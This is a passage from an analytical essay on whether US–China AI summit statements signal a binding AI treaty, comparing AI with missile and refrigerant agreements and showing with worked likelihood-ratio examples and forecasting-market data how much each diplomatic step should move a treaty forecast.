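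On this view, the chances of a treaty depend mainly on what the two governments fear. *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (South China Morning Post, 2026) reports that both worry about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI, so they might agree fairly easily on a rule against that. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that he expects fatal AI mistakes to recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". If he is right, an accident will do more than summits to bring about a treaty.

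This view explains every outcome a little too easily, because one can always infer whether the interest was there from whether a treaty appeared. HFCs are harder for it to explain, because the approaching summit seems to have helped change China's position.

Shared interests probably explain most of why some statements led to binding rules and others didn't, and summits explain some of how soon the rules came. The view that statements substitute for rules fits best where nobody could check the promise, which is unfortunately true of Lima and Shenzhen. The next text on AI should help show which view is right. If the two governments use it to set out who staffs the incident channel and which incidents count, the September agreement will have worked as a step toward binding rules. If they repeat that humans must stay in control and add no duty, there will be stronger evidence that the statements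 are substitutes.

### How AI differs from missiles

#### Private developers

The American and Soviet governments owned the missiles they destroyed and could order soldiers to do the work. Companies build most advanced AI, so a treaty would bind those companies only through domestic law. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article in the Chinese magazine Caixin, Abiri (2026) argues that the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. That is a sensible place to look for a rule, but each government would first have to be able to impose it at home.

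A treaty can work even when private companies make the technology it restricts. Companies make refrigerant gases, and countries apply the Kigali Amendment to them through national regulation. But unlike the makers of those gases, AI companies have no replacement to sell for the systems a treaty might restrict, although some of their leaders have asked governments for common rules.

#### No agreed unit to count

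Inspectors can count missile launchers, but it isn't obvious what they should count for AI. A trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy, and two models of the same size may differ greatly in what they can do. Chips are physical and easier to track, but an inspector who knows where they are would still know little about who uses them, because companies can rent them from abroad.

The most practical substitute is probably the amount of computation used to train a model. Governments can estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. But it measures the effort put into a model rather than the abilities that governments fear.

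#### Fast change

A limit on training computation would become outdated much faster than a limit on missile range. The INF Treaty's limits of 500 and 5,500 km made as much sense in 1987, after six years of talks, as they would have in 1981. Suppose two governments restrict every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation and, to keep the arithmetic simple, that better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability each year. After six years, a developer could match a model trained at the limit with one sixty-fourth of the computation (1/2⁶), and the restriction would not apply.

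Treaties can allow for this. Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten the schedule for a chemical the protocol already covers without ratifying a new treaty, and an AI agreement could let a joint committee lower its threshold every year. But countries would argue again over who gains from each adjustment, and by joining they would accept future limits they could not yet know.

#### A lead that one side wishes to keep

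In 1985 the United States and the Soviet Union promised that they would "not seek to achieve military superiority". They kept competing, but each could destroy the other many times over, so neither expected one class of missile to decide the contest. American officials talk about AI differently. On the day he announced the understanding on military AI, Bessent said the best protection was for American labs "to maintain their substantial lead", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said in early December that the United States insists on a "favorable balance of power" in the region, though he also spoke of being open to a deal.

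A country that is ahead will resist any limit that lets its rival catch up, and the rival will resist any that keeps it behind. The Soviet Union had the larger missile force in Europe and gave up more, but it kept its long-range weapons and had a leader who thought the medium-range ones were of little use. Few people in Washington or Beijing think advanced AI is of little use. The Straits Times reported that Bessent also told CNBC the agreement on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition". That may well be true, and it would explain why both sides could accept it. Rules on accidents, criminals and nuclear decisions may also be possible because they don't limit that competition.

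#### A successor's freedom to drop the words

The Trump administration broke no law when it let the talks promised at Woodside lapse. When it returned to the subject, it also changed who handled the talks. According to Fudan University, diplomats and science officials handled the first dialogue, while trade negotiators are in charge of the new one. The university expected this change to shift the talks towards export controls and the governance of AI models. Bessent's staff therefore could not simply continue the State Department's work.

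This problem is not unique to AI, and it can help a treaty. The INF Treaty depended on Gorbachev's freedom to abandon what earlier Soviet leaders had said. Reagan was president throughout the missile negotiations, while the Soviet Union went through four leaders, the last of whom wanted a deal. On AI, the US presidency has changed hands while Xi has stayed in office. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a negotiation that began in September 2026 and lasted as long as the INF talks would finish in the final months of the next president's term.

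## How far a statement should move a forecast

How far a summit statement should move a treaty forecast depends on the statement's likelihood ratio and on how likely the treaty was beforehand. The percentages in the examples below are illustrative, because there are too few real cases to measure them.

### A worked example

If a forecast starts with a 5 percent chance that the United States and China will conclude a binding agreement on AI within three years, then out of 1,000 imaginary versions of that period, 50 include an agreement and 950 do not.

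Suppose 50 of 1,000 possible histories end in an agreement, and the leaders make a general statement of concern about AI in 90 percent of those 50 and 60 percent of the other 950. The statement then appears in 45 histories with an agreement and 570 without one. Hearing it should raise the forecast from 5 percent to about 7 percent (45 out of 615). The increase is small because leaders often make such statements when no treaty follows.

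Now suppose the leaders issue a joint mandate, with named negotiators and a date, in 60 percent of the histories that end in an agreement and in 10 percent of the others. The mandate appears in 30 histories with an agreement and 95 without one, so the chance of an agreement rises to 30 out of 125, or 24 percent. A mandate is much better evidence than a general statement because leaders rarely issue one when no agreement follows, though many of the histories with an agreement have no mandate.

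The calculation is quicker with odds. A 5 percent chance means odds of 1 to 19. The general statement has a likelihood ratio of 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 19. The mandate has a ratio of 60 ÷ 10 = 6, so it would move the original odds to 6 to 19, or a 24 percent chance.

The result depends on the starting chance and on how often leaders issue mandates that don't lead to an agreement. If they issued mandates in 20 percent rather than 10 percent of the cases without an agreement, the ratio would fall to 3.

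| Chance beforehand | After a general statement (ratio 1.5) | After a mandate (ratio 3) | After a mandate (ratio 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 3% | 6% |
| 5% | 7% | 14% | 24% |
| 10% | 14% | 25% | 40% |
| 20% | 27% | 43% | 60% |

Two people can therefore agree on how strongly a mandate signals a treaty and still disagree about how likely a treaty is. Someone who first put the chance at 1 percent would still think a treaty very unlikely, while someone who started at 20 percent would now expect one.

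A ratio of 6 may be too high, judging by the ten older commitments. Leaders asked for a binding text and set a date in two of the four that led to a rule in force (legal assistance and climate) and in one of the six that did not (Vladivostok), which gives a ratio of 3. But if Vladivostok counted as a success because both leaders signed the treaty that followed, SALT II, none of the failures would have had such a mandate and the ratio would be infinite. One doubtful case can change the answer that much, so any ratio for a mandate is largely a matter of judgement.

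The September 2026 texts fall between the two examples because they set a month for the next exchange but contained no rule for officials to negotiate. A likelihood ratio of 2 seems about right, which would raise a 5 percent forecast to just under 10 percent.

### Four traps

People remember the Geneva summit of 1985 because a treaty followed, and they forget most summits that led to nothing. This makes statements look like better evidence than they are. If a forecaster forgot half the general statements that no treaty followed, the 60 percent in the example would fall to 30, the ratio would double to 3, and the forecast would rise to 14 percent instead of 7. Forecasters can avoid this error by listing everything leaders promised at a summit and then checking what happened to each promise.

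Forecasters can also go wrong by treating repeated statements as independent evidence. American and Chinese leaders made statements about AI risk at five meetings from Woodside to Shenzhen. A forecaster who gave each a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would go from 5 percent to 29 percent without having seen a draft rule. But a leader who has expressed concern once will probably do so again whether or not a treaty is coming. If a second statement follows the first in 95 percent of cases with an agreement and 90 percent of cases without one, it moves the forecast only from 7.3 to 7.7 percent.

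In July 2026, Xi said countries must work together to keep AI under human control, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. He said much the same in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, so the later remarks added little new information. The Lima sentence deserved more weight because China had not accepted its principle before.

Recent statements are easy to misjudge because they have had no time to succeed or fail. By early December 2026 the Washington texts were ten weeks old and the Shenzhen claims about two. Counting both as failures would lower the success rate from four in ten to four in twelve. But a hopeful forecaster could keep calling a statement "recent" for years, so it helps to set a deadline at the start and lower the forecast as it approaches. If an agreement were equally likely at any point in the three years,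 a 5 percent chance would fall to about 2.6 percent after 18 months without one. In practice the chance should probably fall more slowly, because negotiations tend to produce agreements near the end of the period.

Forecasters also tend to overlook the statements that leaders don't make. Before the September summit, American officials wanted a joint working group on AI with technical expertise and the authority to negotiate, according to Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*. The published results included no such group. Suppose the leaders had a 30 percent chance of announcing one at that summit if an agreement is coming, and a 10 percent chance if not. The chance of no announcement is then 70 percent if an agreement is coming and 90 percent if not, so a forecast of 5 percent should fall to about 4 percent.

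The fall is small because few people expected the group. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University, had told the same newspaper that it was unlikely. Those who had hoped for more should have lowered their forecasts further. In a Carnegie Endowment commentary, *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, Prescott (2026) concluded that the two governments and the AI industry had chosen "ceremony over action".

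Statements against limits on AI are evidence too. In September 2026 Trump called warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy", and the Chinese government rejected calls to slow development, CBS News reported. On 8 September the FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese laboratories of systematically extracting data from American competitors, and China threatened to retaliate if Washington punished them, according to Hindustan Times. A forecaster who updated on every friendly remark but ignored statements like these would become too optimistic about a treaty.

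### What published forecasts show

The longest public series comes from Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' probability estimates. Its question *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* concerns a treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". In a companion question, *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, volunteers estimate the probability that the two countries will have signed one.

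| Date of the estimate | Both countries party to a treaty: 2030, 2035, 2040 | Both countries have signed one: 2030, 2035, 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October 2024 | 20%, 30%, 37% | – |
| 26 December 2024 | 20%, 30%, 37% | 35%, 58%, 70% |
| 22 January 2025 | – | 35%, 59%, 71% |
| 4 July 2025 | 19%, 30%, 40% | – |
| August to October 2025 | 16%, 25%, – | 26%, 40%, 50% |

Biden and Xi issued the Lima statement between the first two dates, and the Metaculus estimates were the same on both. Forecasters may have thought the statement unimportant, or Trump's election win in the same period may have offset any optimism about it. It may also be that hardly anyone updated their answers. The question about being party to a treaty had only about 22 forecasters in late 2025, according to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*.

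The wording of the question affects these estimates much more than the Lima statement did. In December 2024 the forecasters gave a 35 percent chance that a treaty would be signed by 2030, but only a 20 percent chance that both countries would be party to one. The two can differ because a country may sign a treaty and never ratify it, as the United States did with SALT II. Both estimates had fallen by late 2025, after months in which the leaders' published conversations didn't mention AI risk. Such silence should lower the estimates, but with so few forecasters, one or two people could have caused the change.

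There is even less evidence for 2026. On 4 June, after the May summit in Beijing, Metaculus forecasters, apparently 144 of them, gave a 9 percent chance that the United States and China would "reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029". No estimate for this question is known from before that summit or after the September one, so we can't tell whether either summit changed the forecast. The question's title does not require the agreement to be binding, so the chance of a binding one should be lower, and 5 percent is a reasonable starting point.

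Prediction markets are less informative because so few people trade on the subject. On Manifold, where traders use play money, the implied chance of a signed US–China agreement restricting frontier AI research before 2027 was 9 percent on 7 March 2026 and 6 percent three days later, though the presidents did not meet in between. Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* (2026) is a market on whether the two governments will commit to a single set of technical safety tests by the end of 2027. Its price of 25 percent is meaningless because nobody had traded, and the automated analysis on the same page puts the chance at 7 percent.

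In one real-money market, people bet on whether Trump's administration would announce an AI safety channel with China by 22 May 2026. On 13 May, as Trump's visit to Beijing began, the implied chance fell from 65 percent to 38 percent within a few hours, according to Struct, a site that lists such trades. The total volume was $72. Because a handful of small bets could move the price by 27 points, it is not a useful measure of what people expected from the summit.

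A conditional question would be more useful, such as how likely a treaty is if the presidents appoint negotiators and how likely it is if they don't. Metaculus asked a similar question about TikTok. Eleven forecasters put the chance of a US–China AI treaty at 1 percent if the United States banned the app or forced its sale, and at 5 percent if it did not. The first condition was met, and there was no treaty by the deadline.

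Conditional forecasting questions are rare. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post from November 2026, explains that markets have to refund bets when the condition isn't met, and that the questions attract few customers. AI systems now match top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that they did significantly worse on conditional ones.

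Specialists have mostly given their forecasts in words rather than numbers. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, wrote before the New York talks that nobody should expect them to produce a treaty. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicted a process of at least one to two years, ending in several layers of cooperation rather than one arms control treaty.

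Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the security consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed arms control negotiators and concluded that no treaty will happen if things continue as they are. In Shapira's interview with them, *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris gives two reasons: the Senate would have to ratify a treaty, and nobody can yet verify a Chinese slowdown with confidence. The second reason is stronger, because a president could often avoid Senate ratification by using an executive agreement.

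The brothers expect an AI disaster with many deaths to make Trump and Xi negotiate directly. Jiang also thought progress might need "some accident or crisis". Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* cites the Partial Test Ban Treaty as a precedent, which followed the Cuban Missile Crisis and high-yield nuclear tests. A disaster could therefore move a forecast more than any statement, but not always upwards. If Beijing mistook an American accident for an attack, the chance of an agreement might fall for years.

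### What to watch for next

The steps below are ordered by how much each should move a forecast that starts at 5 percent. The ratios are again illustrative, and their order matters more than their exact values.

| Next step | Ratio | New forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Both governments propose written rules that would limit their own conduct | 10 | 34% |
| The presidents name negotiators, a subject and a date for a binding text | 6 | 24% |
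| Officials jointly test a way to check compliance | 4 | 17% |
| Both countries require AI companies to report serious incidents | 2.5 | 12% |
| The incident channel has staff and agreed thresholds, and both sides use it | 1.8 | 9% |
| Officials hold another session of the AI dialogue | 1.2 | 6% |
| The presidents repeat that humans must control AI | 1.05 | 5% |

Forecasters should not multiply all these ratios together. Counting both a mandate and draft rules in full would put the chance of a treaty at 76 percent, which is far too high because negotiators with a mandate normally produce drafts.

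Draft rules should move a forecast most, because every older commitment that led to a limit followed proposals or talks, and because both governments would have to overcome strong resistance to write them. Aalok Mehta of the Wadhwani AI Center told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance. Chris McGuire has argued for agreements that include modest constraints on American AI, but MacCarthy and Schonander reject that aim for the dialogue. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals for limits as a trap. A Chinese draft that restricted Chinese developers would therefore be especially strong evidence. A proposal from only one government would count for much less, since it could be designed for the other to refuse.

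A mandate is slightly weaker evidence than drafts from both sides, because officials can meet on schedule for years without writing anything. A mandate to negotiate a binding agreement would still be a clear advance on the September texts.

Joint work on verification ranks high because it would deal with the obstacle that defeated several earlier pledges. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to restrict the scale of AI training, and makes verification central because the countries do not trust each other. An exchange of papers on testing would not count as joint work on verification. If the two governments let each other's experts test a method for measuring training in a real data centre, they would give up some secrecy, which they would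 be unlikely to do just for publicity.

Domestic reporting laws are more ambiguous evidence, since each country has its own reasons to want them, but they would give officials powers that a treaty would need. The Asia Society argues that without agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds, leaders' support creates "a channel rather than a process". It says that China has no body clearly empowered to evaluate the risks from the most advanced AI, and that the American evaluation process begun in June 2026 is voluntary and incomplete.

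A working incident channel would show that the governments can agree on definitions, but it would not necessarily lead to limits. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, which urges Washington to talk but sign nothing, points out that the Cold War hotline was valuable for communicating in crises, not for producing arms control treaties. The United States and the Soviet Union did sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, less than two months after agreeing on the hotline, but the Cuban Missile Crisis had given them reasons to want both.

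Officials met in Geneva in 2024 without starting a negotiation, so another session would mainly show that the dialogue is continuing. The action plan promised in Shenzhen belongs near the top of the table if it contains a mandate on AI, and at the bottom if it only repeats the call for human control.
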